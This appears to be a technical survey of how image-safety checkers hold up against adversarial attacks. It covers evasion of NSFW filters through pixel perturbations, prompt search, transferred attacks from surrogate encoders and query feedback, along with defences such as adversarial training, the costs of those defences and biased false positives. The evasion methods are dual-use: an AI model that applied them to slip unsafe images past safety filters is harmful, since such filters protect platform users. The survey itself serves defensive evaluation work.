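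RobustBench, a public leaderboard and code library for robust image classifiers, ranks models using AutoAttack. In an example from its documentation, a model has 58.0% robust accuracy under a simple PGD attack at 8/255, and the example then moves on to a more accurate attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports leading scores of around 60% on the most commonly reported test, CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

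Those leading models had trained against worst-case perturbations. PerspectiveVision's test was easier because it had two classes instead of ten, used less than a third of the perturbation budget, and left out images that the model had misclassified before the attack. A score of 92.6% is therefore possible, but it would be remarkable for a model with no adversarial training. Results on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs are also at best a rough guide to how a checker would perform on full-size generated pictures.

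Defences that use randomness should be tested with attacks designed for them. *PDA* (2026) describes a defence for LLaVA that requires no retraining and, at inference, randomly paraphrases the text input and breaks it into parts. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient for one random version, which may differ from the versions the defence draws later. The paper therefore adds attacks aimed at the random components, along with budgets above its default of 2/255. Attacks on random defences usually average the gradient over many draws. Without this step, a vision-language checker that rephrased its safety question at random could look more robust than it was.

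### Other budgets and norms

Robustness at one budget implies robustness at every smaller budget, because the larger set of allowed changes includes the smaller one. It does not guarantee robustness at larger budgets, though some may remain. The robust-CLIP detector that Croce and colleagues tested still labelled 75% of unsafe images correctly at 8/255, twice its training budget. UnsafeBench used only one budget, so PerspectiveVision's robustness to larger changes is unknown.

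Changing the way a test measures perturbations can matter more than changing the budget. For an image with *n* values, the per-pixel (ℓ∞) and total (ℓ₂) sizes of a perturbation satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

In a picture with 150,528 values, changing each by 4/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of about 6.1. An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of 6.1 could instead change 37 values from 0 to 1, which the per-pixel limit forbids. Robustness to every per-pixel change of up to 4/255 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ₂ changes of up to 4/255, which can move a single value by at most four steps on the 255-step scale.

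Actual networks do better than this guarantee, but they can still lose much of their accuracy. Dai and colleagues trained one network only on ℓ₂ perturbations, and it was less than half as accurate under a per-pixel attack as under an ℓ₂ attack.

### Attacks through the prompt

Users of a hosted generator can't perturb the finished picture, but an attacker with copies of the generator and the checker could use both sets of weights to search for a prompt that produces an unsafe image the checker misses. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) designed the output checker *Espresso* with this kind of attacker in mind.

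Stable Diffusion's filter measures how close an image's CLIP vector is to each forbidden concept, so an attacker can move the vector away in any direction. Espresso compares the vector *x̂* with a forbidden concept *cᵤ* and an acceptable one *cₐ*, and blocks the image if the score

$$g(\hat x)=\frac{e^{\tau\cos(\hat x,\,c_u)}}{e^{\tau\cos(\hat x,\,c_u)}+e^{\tau\cos(\hat x,\,c_a)}}$$

exceeds a threshold *Γ*. CLIP's default temperature corresponds to *τ* = 100. To pass, an image now has to be close enough to the acceptable concept relative to the forbidden one. The team paired violence with "peaceful" and nudity with "clean". They had tried "clothed" for nudity, but the filter then blocked acceptable pictures with very little exposed skin.

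They also fine-tuned CLIP to bring the vectors of unsafe images and unsafe prompts closer together and move them away from those of acceptable images and prompts. The training data was ten unsafe and ten acceptable prompts with one image each, and included no adversarial examples. Training took about nine minutes on one GPU.

To test robustness, Das and colleagues adapted four prompt attacks to account for defences and added SneakyPrompt, an attack designed for filters. They compared Espresso with the MultiHeaded classifier, which they trained on 776 images. The table shows the lowest and highest false negative rates (%) across the five attacks.

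| Content | MultiHeaded | Espresso |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0–95 | 0–40 |
| Violence | 50–91 | 8–38 |
| Disturbing | 30–100 | 2–70 |
| Hateful | 48–100 | 2–37 |

Espresso missed fewer unsafe images in nearly every comparison. But an attacker who chose the most effective of the five attacks for each category would still get 37% to 70% of the unsafe images through. An attack that directly optimised the filter's score for the finished image might do better, because the four adapted attacks instead steer the prompt's text vector towards the acceptable concept.

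Some of Espresso's robustness may also come from blocking too many harmless images. Das and colleagues report a low false positive rate on their test captions, but on a separate validation set, their chosen settings for the violence filter blocked 50% of images made from harmless captions, compared with 6% for the nudity filter.

Espresso also has a certified bound, a mathematical guarantee against every perturbation of a certain size. The proof first limits how much the score can change when an attacker adds noise *δ* to the image's vector:

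$$|g(\hat x+\delta)-g(\hat x)|\le\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\hat x\|-\|\delta\|}$$

If the filter blocks the original image, it will also block the altered one as long as this change is smaller than the gap between the score and the threshold. If *d* stands for that gap, the guarantee holds for noise up to this share of the vector's length:

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\hat x\|}\le\frac{2d}{\tau+2d}$$

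With *τ* = 100 and a threshold of 0.5, the guarantee covers only changes of up to about 1% of the vector's length, even for an image with the maximum score of 1. Das and colleagues describe the bound as loose, so the filter can probably tolerate larger changes.

They regard the setting as generous to the attacker, since a real user controls the prompt and can't add noise to the vector. But the guarantee covers only small changes to images the filter already blocks. A new prompt produces a new image, whose vector may lie on the safe side from the start. The bound also doesn't directly cover pixel changes, because it doesn't limit how far a change of 2/255 can move CLIP's vector. FARE trains the encoder to keep that movement small, but it estimates the largest movement with PGD, so it can't guarantee a limit.

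Das and colleagues also tried to turn pixel attacks into prompt attacks. They used PGD to make perturbed images that evaded Espresso, then searched for prompts that would reproduce them. The generated images looked very different from the perturbed ones and did not evade the filter. Prompt search captures an image only approximately, and the team suggests that the generator's denoising also removes the fine pattern. The experiment was preliminary, but it supports the view that a checker that is fragile under PGD can be harder to evade through prompts.

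One paper proposes adversarial training on images that have evaded the filter, as extra protection against future attacks. It gives a loss function but leaves the experiment to future work.

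## How much robustness carries over to transferred attacks

A transferred attack's success rate depends on both the checker and the surrogate, the substitute model the attacker uses to prepare the attack. This makes transfer test results harder to interpret than white-box results.

### Why attacks transfer

The linear classifier used earlier to compare random and worst-case noise also shows when an attack transfers. It had 150,528 weights, each +0.001 or −0.001. Suppose the surrogate and the target are both classifiers of this kind, and the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. If the two classifiers' weights have the same sign for a share *q* of the values, then at ε = 4/255 the target's score falls by

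$$(2q-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\approx(2q-1)\times 2.36$$

When the signs agree only by chance (*q* = 0.5), the effects cancel. At *q* = 0.55 the score falls by 0.24, about 39 times the typical shift from random noise. An explicit picture with a score of 1.2 would pass as safe once *q* reached about 0.75. For an attack to transfer, then, the two models have to be similar, but they don't have to be close copies.

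In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Two networks have similar gradients when they rely on the same features, which is likely if they were trained on similar tasks and images. Two nudity detectors trained on the same web images might even rely on the same accidental cues, such as the lighting typical of one website.

A shared encoder makes the gradients more alike still. If a checker consists of a CLIP encoder *φ* and a linear layer with weights *w*, the gradient of its score with respect to the image is

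$$\nabla_x\,\big(w\cdot\phi(x)\big)=J_\phi(x)^{\top}w$$

where *J*φ records how each number in CLIP's vector changes with each pixel value. Every checker built on the same unmodified encoder has the same *J*φ, so a company that keeps only the final layer secret hides only *w*. Attacks that ignored this layer still fooled LAION's detector on most unsafe images, as Croce and colleagues found.

Keeping a checker's CLIP encoder secret gives it only limited protection against attack. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) prepared patterns on public CLIP encoders (the surrogates) and tested them on nine other CLIP encoders that sorted pictures into everyday categories. Each test added the same pattern to every image, with a budget of 12/255. A pattern prepared on one surrogate reduced the encoders' accuracy by 48.4% on average, and one prepared on 64 surrogates reduced it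 by 75.6%. (These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 40% accuracy counts as 50%.) The second pattern also lowered LLaVA's captioning and question-answering scores by between a quarter and two-fifths.

### What weakens transfer

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe trying to test large companies' models. They got stuck on how to train a surrogate because they didn't know the companies' training data, class proportions or architectures. They then designed an experiment around these unknowns, called DUMB for dataset sources, model architecture and balance.

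Differences in architecture reduced transfer the most. When the surrogate and the target had different designs, most attacks barely worked, presumably because the networks combine pixels differently and their gradients are less similar. The source of the data also matters, because each collection has quirks that a network can learn. So does class balance, because a network trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class, which leaves images of the rarer class closer to the decision boundary.

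When the target was trained to tell men from women on data that was 20% men and 80% women, attacks that disguised men as women worked regardless of the surrogate's class balance, while disguising women as men was very hard. If this carries over to output checkers, a checker trained on few unsafe images would be easiest to fool into passing unsafe images as safe, which is what attackers want.

Attacks also transferred better on harder tasks. They transferred poorly when the task was telling bicycles from motorbikes, where the networks made almost no mistakes. The networks made more mistakes telling men from women, and on that task TIFGSM, an attack designed to transfer, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight conditions. Unsafe-image detection is probably more like the harder task, because checkers misclassify many clean images.

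### Training on other models' perturbations

Early adversarial training left classifiers vulnerable to transferred attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied ImageNet classifiers trained on one-step perturbations computed from their own gradients. The training distorted the loss around each image so that a single gradient step no longer pointed in a direction useful to an attacker, which is a form of gradient masking. Perturbations computed on another network still worked because they didn't depend on that gradient.

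To fix this, they took some of the perturbations from fixed networks trained beforehand. For each batch, the program picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones as the source and replaces half the images with perturbed versions. The current network can't change the fixed networks' gradients, so masking its own gradient no longer helps it against those perturbations. The table gives error rates (%) for one architecture at a budget of 16/256. The last column is for the most damaging transferred attack, prepared on networks not used in training.

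| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| One-step adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The ensemble method slightly reduced white-box robustness but greatly improved robustness to transferred attacks. It did not protect against stronger white-box attacks, including multi-step ones.

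The gain against transferred attacks also shrank as attacks improved. The ensemble network led the first round of a 2017 competition with an average accuracy of 95.3% on attacked images, but Tramèr and colleagues later acknowledged more elaborate transferred attacks could significantly reduce their models' accuracy. The competition's overall winner, which used denoising, also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble network.

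Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend against attackers who use public models as surrogates. On ImageNet it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack they tried, compared with 36% for the best network trained against white-box attacks. Training for the expected surrogates can therefore work much better than training for the worst case, as long as attackers use public models. That assumption excludes attackers who train a surrogate privately or learn from the target's outputs.

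### When adversarial training helped and hurt

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) asked whether adversarial training is worthwhile when attackers have imperfect surrogates. They used the three tasks from the earlier DUMB study, which were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 photographs through Bing and another 10,000 through Google. They trained three older network designs (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, and used every combination as both a surrogate and a target.

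They trained each target in ten ways. One used only clean images, and the other nine replaced a fifth of the training set with altered ones:

- **One-step or PGD perturbations**, separately or together, from a network of the same design.
- **Surrogate training**, with perturbations from networks of other designs.
- **Curriculum training**, with perturbations prepared in advance whose size grows during training.
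- **Adaptive training**, which also increases the size but computes each perturbation against the network as it learns.
- **Simple alterations**, either Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or a mixture that includes blur and recolouring.

Only the adaptive method is adversarial training in the sense used here, because it keeps searching for the current network's errors. The fixed perturbations also had a very large budget of 0.2 (51/255).

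With 13 attacks, the study made 129,600 evaluations. Marchiori and colleagues scored the defences by attack mitigation rate, the relative fall in attack success rate (ASR) after retraining:

$$\text{AMR}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

Retraining usually helped against strong attacks. Adaptive training often cut their success rate by more than 60%, and by up to 96.69% on the bicycle task. Curriculum and surrogate training also worked well. Training on the mixture of simple alterations gave smaller but steadier gains against weaker attacks and did little against the strongest.

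However, retraining made the network more vulnerable in 20.53% of the evaluations. Marchiori and colleagues write that these failures were most common when both the architecture and the data differed, but their percentages are shares of all failures, and some conditions had many more tests than others. The table corrects for the unequal numbers of tests. Its last column is an estimate that applies the overall 20.53% failure rate to the surrogate attacks, the only attacks in the paper's breakdown.

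| Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Share of tests | Share of failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | 4.2% | 1.6% | 8% |
| same | same | different | 12.5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| different | same | same | 4.2% | 2.2% | 11% |
| different | same | different | 12.5% | 7.4% | 12% |
| same | different | same | 8.3% | 10.8% | 27% |
| same | different | different | 25.0% | 32.0% | 26% |
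| different | different | same | 8.3% | 9.8% | 24% |
| different | different | different | 25.0% | 28.7% | 24% |

Differences in architecture account for nearly all of the pattern. Retraining backfired in about one in four tests when the architectures differed and about one in nine when they matched. Differences in data source and class balance mattered far less.

These failures are less serious than they sound, because attacks from a different architecture rarely worked even before retraining, and the mitigation rate exaggerates small changes when success rates are low. If an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, although only one more image in a hundred gets through. Nearly three-quarters of the failures involved attacks in the weakest of five bands, which had succeeded at most 20% of the time before retraining. In the strongest band, failures were rare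 and the average loss was under 3%.

The study also never tested an attacker who had access to the retrained network. All the surrogates had ordinary training, so even in the condition that Marchiori and colleagues call white-box, the attacker has only an undefended model related to the target.

Like unsafe-image detection, the tasks have two classes, and the task of telling men from women produces a fair number of errors on clean images. However, the tasks don't involve a written policy, and none of the networks uses CLIP. The DUMB image collections also exclude paintings and sketches, which output checkers tend to miss. The results are good evidence that a mismatch between surrogate and target matters, but the percentages won't carry over to a CLIP-based checker.

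In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied adversarial training to a task closer to generated images. They retrained five detectors of manipulated faces with a perturbation budget of 9/255. Before retraining, attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time when the surrogate and target had different designs. Training on three attacks and all five designs cut this to 6.2%, but the test perturbations came from the same attacks and designs. When they trained on two of the attacks, without the other designs, and tested on the third, attacks succeeded between 38.9% and 39.9% of the time.

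The gain disappeared on faces from another dataset, where attacks built on surrogates of other designs succeeded 55.8% of the time before the most varied retraining and 57.0% after it. Only the test images had changed, so the loss came from unfamiliar images rather than poorly matched surrogates. Developers who retrain a checker on one generator's images may similarly lose the added robustness when they replace the generator.

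### Robust CLIP encoders under transfer

Huang and colleagues also tested their patterns on two adversarially trained CLIP encoders, FARE and TeCoA, both trained with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy (%), averaged over eight datasets of everyday images.

| Type of perturbation | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel limit of 12/255 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
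| Small total size (ℓ₂) | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Visible patch | 96.2 | 95.8 |

The first row is a strong result for adversarial training, because the pattern was six times larger than anything in training and both encoders still lost far less than the 75.6% average for ordinary encoders. That average is only a rough comparison, since it covers nine different designs. The other rows show that the protection is narrow: a patch removed nearly all the accuracy of both encoders, neither of which had trained against patches.

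Even the attacker in the first row was fairly weak, using one pattern for every image and preparing it on ordinary encoders. Robust models may make better surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) experimented with 36 image classifiers and found that perturbations prepared on adversarially trained models transferred better than those prepared on ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite with one-step adversarial training, probably because a masked gradient is a poor guide to attacking any target. If the newer finding holds for CLIP, a published robust encoder protects the checkers that use it against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other checkers.

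### What a low success rate can mean

When few transferred attacks succeed, the checker may be robust or the surrogate may be poor. Testing the same perturbations on the checker from before retraining helps distinguish the two. If they rarely fool the old version either, the test provides little information about the new one. If they often fool the old version but not the new one, retraining has helped against attacks made with that surrogate, but attacks made with a better one might still succeed.

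If a checker is built on a public encoder, an attacker can use that encoder as the surrogate. Privately fine-tuning CLIP makes the surrogate less exact, but nobody seems to have measured how much fine-tuning is needed before attacks prepared on the original model stop working. Until someone does, a cautious developer should assume that the attacker has most of the network.

Transfer tests usually allow one attempt per image and no feedback, so their results are too optimistic for a service that anyone can query. Even from a plain "blocked" or "allowed" response, attackers can learn when to try again. If each attempt had a 6.2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 27% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because real attempts on the same image tend to fail together. Attackers can learn more from confidence scores, since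 they can use small changes in the score to estimate the target's own gradient. The quality of the surrogate then matters much less. DUMBer included one score-based attack, but that attack queried the surrogate, not the target.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that query feedback made transferred attacks on three ordinary output checkers more effective. A provider can limit the feedback by returning only a verdict and watching for long runs of nearly identical images. These measures slow attackers but don't make the classifier more robust, so their effect needs to be tested separately from that of retraining.

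## What retraining costs in clean accuracy

Nearly all the images a classifier checks are harmless and unaltered, so retraining that stops some attackers can still do more harm than good if it makes the classifier less accurate on other images.

### What three points of accuracy mean

Suppose a service checks 1,000,000 images, of which 1% are unsafe, and retraining raises the checker's false positive rate from 2% to 5% and lowers its recall from 95% to 92%.

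| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe images wrongly blocked | 19,800 | 49,500 |
| Unsafe images missed | 500 | 800 |
| Share of blocked images that are unsafe | 32.4% | 15.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.97% | 94.97% |

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy comes from the 29,700 additional safe images blocked. The 300 additional missed unsafe images account for only 0.03 points. Even if recall had dropped to 65%, with the false positive rate still at 2%, accuracy would have been 97.67%, compared with 99% for a program that approved every image.

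Reporting both error rates is better, but it can still mislead if the two checkers use different thresholds. A higher threshold blocks fewer safe images but misses more unsafe ones, so a checker can look better on one error rate only because its developer chose a different threshold. A fair comparison sets both thresholds so that each checker blocks the same share of safe images, say 2%, and then compares recall. In the example, raising the retrained checker's threshold until its false positive rate returned to 2% would lower its recall below 92%. If recall fell to 85%, the retrained checker would miss 1,000 more unsafe images than the original, with the same number of false alarms.

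The robustness test should use the same threshold as the clean accuracy test. Otherwise a developer could raise recall on attacked images by blocking more images of every kind. The test also needs plenty of safe images. With 1,000 of them, a 2% false positive rate means 20 errors, and the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Their example has two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and gives the classifier one reliable feature and *d* very weak ones:

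$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose the reliable feature is right with probability *p* = 0.95, and each of the *d* = 10,000 weak features has mean *ηy*, with *η* = 0.03. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but their average has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

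If an attacker shifts every feature by up to 0.06, the average can move from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, and the more accurate classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The other classifier is still 95% accurate, because the reliable feature is +1 or −1 and a shift that small hardly changes it.

No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. After the attack, an image whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly like an unaltered image of the opposite class whose reliable feature happens to mislead. Any classifier that labels the unaltered image correctly must mislabel the attacked one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that

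$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can also reach 95%. More training data would not raise these limits, because the tradeoff comes from the features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes useful but non-robust features, which help a model classify ordinary images but which an attacker can manipulate to indicate the wrong class. Clean accuracy may fall if adversarial training removes these features.

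*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that people recognise objects accurately and barely notice these perturbations, which suggests that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. That reply is weaker for unsafe images, because people assign the labels by looking at the pictures, and a change of 4/255 would rarely alter their judgement. An accurate and robust checker should therefore be possible in principle, though current training methods may not be able to find one. The theorem shows that a conflict can exist, but it does not establish one for nudity detection.

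Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added training images, the advantage shrank and then reversed. A developer with a few hundred labelled unsafe images might therefore lose less clean accuracy than one with a large dataset.

### The loss in robust CLIP encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy LLaVA's CLIP encoder loses when it is retrained. TeCoA trains the encoder on ImageNet's labels, while FARE trains it to preserve its original image vectors. The table gives accuracy (%), with the training budget in brackets. The last three columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

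| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Other datasets, clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

With the smaller perturbation budget, TeCoA gained five points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, its training dataset, but lost 13 on other datasets. A developer who tested a retrained checker only on images from the training source could likewise measure an improvement even if accuracy had declined for users.

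Losses also vary widely around these averages. With FARE at 4/255, accuracy on STL-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and trucks, fell only from 99.3% to 96.0%. Accuracy fell more on tasks that depend on fine detail, from 77.9% to 63.8% for telling car models apart and from 79.2% to 58.1% for flower species. It fell further still on satellite photographs, from 62.6% to 18.3%, probably because they look so unlike ImageNet images.

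A vision-language checker answers questions about pictures instead of sorting them into classes. In their closest test to this use, Schlarmann and colleagues asked LLaVA whether a picture contained a named object. LLaVA's F1 was 84.5% with the original encoder, 80.8% with FARE at 2/255 and 76.3% with FARE at 4/255. This would be a substantial loss for a checker that has to answer "Is there a weapon in this image?"

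Robustness to small perturbations doesn't seem to offset these losses by making models more robust in general. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests on naturally difficult images.

### Shrinking the loss

FARE penalises movement away from the original vector, but it puts no limit on how far the vector of an unaltered picture may move. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy could drop sharply early in FARE training, especially with large budgets. Their method adds a constraint for each image:

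$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The developer chooses *ρ*, which sets how far a clean vector may drift relative to its length. During training, a small second network assigns each image a penalty weight, which rises when the drift exceeds this limit and falls when it is below the limit. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tried one fixed penalty for all images, which gave a worse balance between clean and robust accuracy.

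The LORE results come from a smaller CLIP encoder than the one in the table, so they can be compared fairly only with other results from the same study. The original encoder averaged 64.0% clean accuracy on 13 datasets. After training at 4/255, that average fell to 44.7% with FARE and 50.2% with LORE, so even LORE lost nearly 14 points. Under attack at the same budget, FARE had 18.2% accuracy and LORE 22.5%.

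The constraint limits the change in the cosine between an image vector and any fixed vector to 2√*ρ*. At *ρ* = 0.1, one of the settings in the study, the limit is 0.63, which is far too loose to reassure a developer whose filter compares cosines with fixed thresholds. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would require *ρ* = 0.0025, and a constraint that tight would probably leave less room to improve robustness.

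Other methods change the training data. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the loss of clean accuracy to ImageNet training that matches every picture of a dog to the same short sentence. Xing, Wang and colleagues instead perturb a million web images and train CLIP to match each one to its own caption, as in CLIP's original training. Penalising changes in the image vectors helped preserve clean accuracy, while penalising changes in the predicted matches helped robustness. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions and reports high clean accuracy and better robustness.

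Adversarial training from the start is the most expensive option. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a model called ΔCLIP this way on DataComp-1B, a web dataset of roughly a billion images. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of OpenAI's CLIP and FARE trained at 4/255.

| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
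| Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 77.5 | 23.7 | 46.1 |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | 71.7 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| Artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 89.1 | 80.2 | 91.3 |
| Sketches | 61.0 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 60.0 |

ΔCLIP nearly matches ordinary CLIP on ImageNet and beats it on artworks and sketches, which is promising for checkers that miss stylised images. However, it does much worse than ordinary CLIP on the hardest photographs. ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on more data, so its gains may come entirely from those differences rather than from adversarial training. A fair comparison would use an equally large model trained on the same images without perturbations, and that model might be even more accurate.

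These results support the claim that scale and better training reduce the loss in clean accuracy, but not that they eliminate it. In experiments on small photographs, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that extra data eventually helped less unless the model was also made larger.

### Similarity or fine recognition?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but in Croce and colleagues' similarity test on the NIGHTS dataset, it raised clean accuracy by 3.4 to 7.4 points across four encoder designs. The table shows one design's scores on several tasks, as percentages. The landmark score measures how highly the encoder ranks other pictures of the same landmark.

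| Task, unaltered images | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (NIGHTS) | 87.2 | 92.3 | 90.6 |
| ImageNet classes | 71.8 | 67.1 | 62.6 |
| 13 other recognition tasks | 71.6 | 56.2 | 60.2 |
| Finding the same Paris landmark | 74.6 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| Recognising gun images as unsafe | 99.1 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| Recognising other images as safe | 83.6 | 83.2 | 85.8 |

The same FARE encoder gained three points on similarity but lost nine on ImageNet. The similarity gain disappeared when Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders on similarity judgements, after which ordinary CLIP reached 95.4% and FARE 95.3%. A developer who trains a classifier on plenty of labelled images probably shouldn't count on a robust encoder to improve clean accuracy.

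Unsafe-image detection seems to fall between the two kinds of task. FARE lost almost no accuracy at separating guns from animals and household objects, although the test favoured it because the pictures came from ImageNet, its training source. It lost somewhat more at separating pornography from neutral pictures. At the error rates measured without the buffer class, if 1% of 1,000,000 images were unsafe, FARE would wrongly block 77,220 safe images and miss 160 unsafe ones, while ordinary CLIP would wrongly block 45,540 and miss 60. The test used only about 500 safe images, so the true difference in false positives could be much smaller or larger.

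The difference between retraining methods was larger than this gap. With a different encoder design, ordinary CLIP recognised 92.6% of the pornographic images and FARE 94.8%, but TeCoA recognised only 32.2%.

These published tests all compare classes that look quite different, so they mostly measure the easier cases. The pornography test left borderline pictures out of its test images. In those pictures, a checker has to tell a bikini from underwear or detect a small explicit detail in a crowded scene. The label then depends on a small region, as it does when telling two car models apart, and robust encoders lose much more accuracy on such tasks. Retraining is therefore likely to reduce clean accuracy only slightly for blatant pornography, but more for pictures near the boundary of the policy.

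### What augmentation costs

Augmentation training lets a network keep using features that an attacker could reverse, because it doesn't search for them. Any loss of clean accuracy comes from the choice of images and from wrong labels. Adding stylised pictures can improve a checker on generated images but make it worse on photographs, particularly if they replace photographs in the training set. MultiHeaded's weak results on real violence may be an example, though its tiny training set could also explain them.

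A low rate of wrong labels can do a lot of damage if the errors are concentrated in one kind of picture. Suppose a developer restyles 100,000 unsafe photographs as paintings, and in 4% of them the restyling removes whatever was unsafe. The training set now has 4,000 harmless paintings labelled "unsafe". If it has only 6,000 correctly labelled harmless paintings, 40% of its harmless paintings are mislabelled. The classifier may then learn to block paintings, while its accuracy on a test set of mostly photographs hardly changes.

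Retraining on art can also fail when the labels are correct. One of the nudity classifiers that Riccio and colleagues fine-tuned passed 78.5% of the censored artworks before fine-tuning but only 57.9% afterwards, even though it was more than 95% accurate on new images from the training sources.

### Which harmless pictures get blocked

False positives are more common for some groups of people than for others. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on two sets of photographs they treated as safe. One set came from an automatic web collection and the other from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Annotators had recorded the perceived gender of the people shown. The table gives false positive rates (%).

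| Classifier | Web, women | Web, men | Everyday, women | Everyday, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Convolutional network (InceptionV3) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

LAION's detector wrongly flagged women in the web photographs about 28 times as often as men. Some of these pictures may have been suggestive, since the web collection was loosely filtered, but Leu and colleagues found that most of those showing women depicted ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. When they covered different parts of the images, they found that women's faces influenced the detector most. In one picture, the detector relied on a woman's face although a man beside her showed much more skin.

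All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. This result is less certain because the datasets had about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. In the audit's table, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 9.1% of pictures of children and 4.0% of pictures of adults, though the accompanying text ranks the classifiers differently. A higher rate for children would fit the filter's design, which lowers its thresholds when a picture resembles a depiction of a child. Many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. The filter also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts.

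Medical pictures and swimwear seem likely to cause similar errors, but the audit has no separate figures for them. It also tested photographs rather than generated images, and none of the classifiers had been adversarially trained, so it can't show whether retraining would narrow or widen these gaps.

The audit shows how much a false positive rate depends on the safe images in the test. At the same threshold, LAION's detector flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people, 2.1% of the everyday photographs and 7.5% of the web photographs. A developer who chose a threshold that gave a 2% false positive rate on landscapes would block far more than 2% of portraits. The safe images used to set the threshold should resemble what users generate or upload, and the developer should check the rate separately for women, men, children and art.
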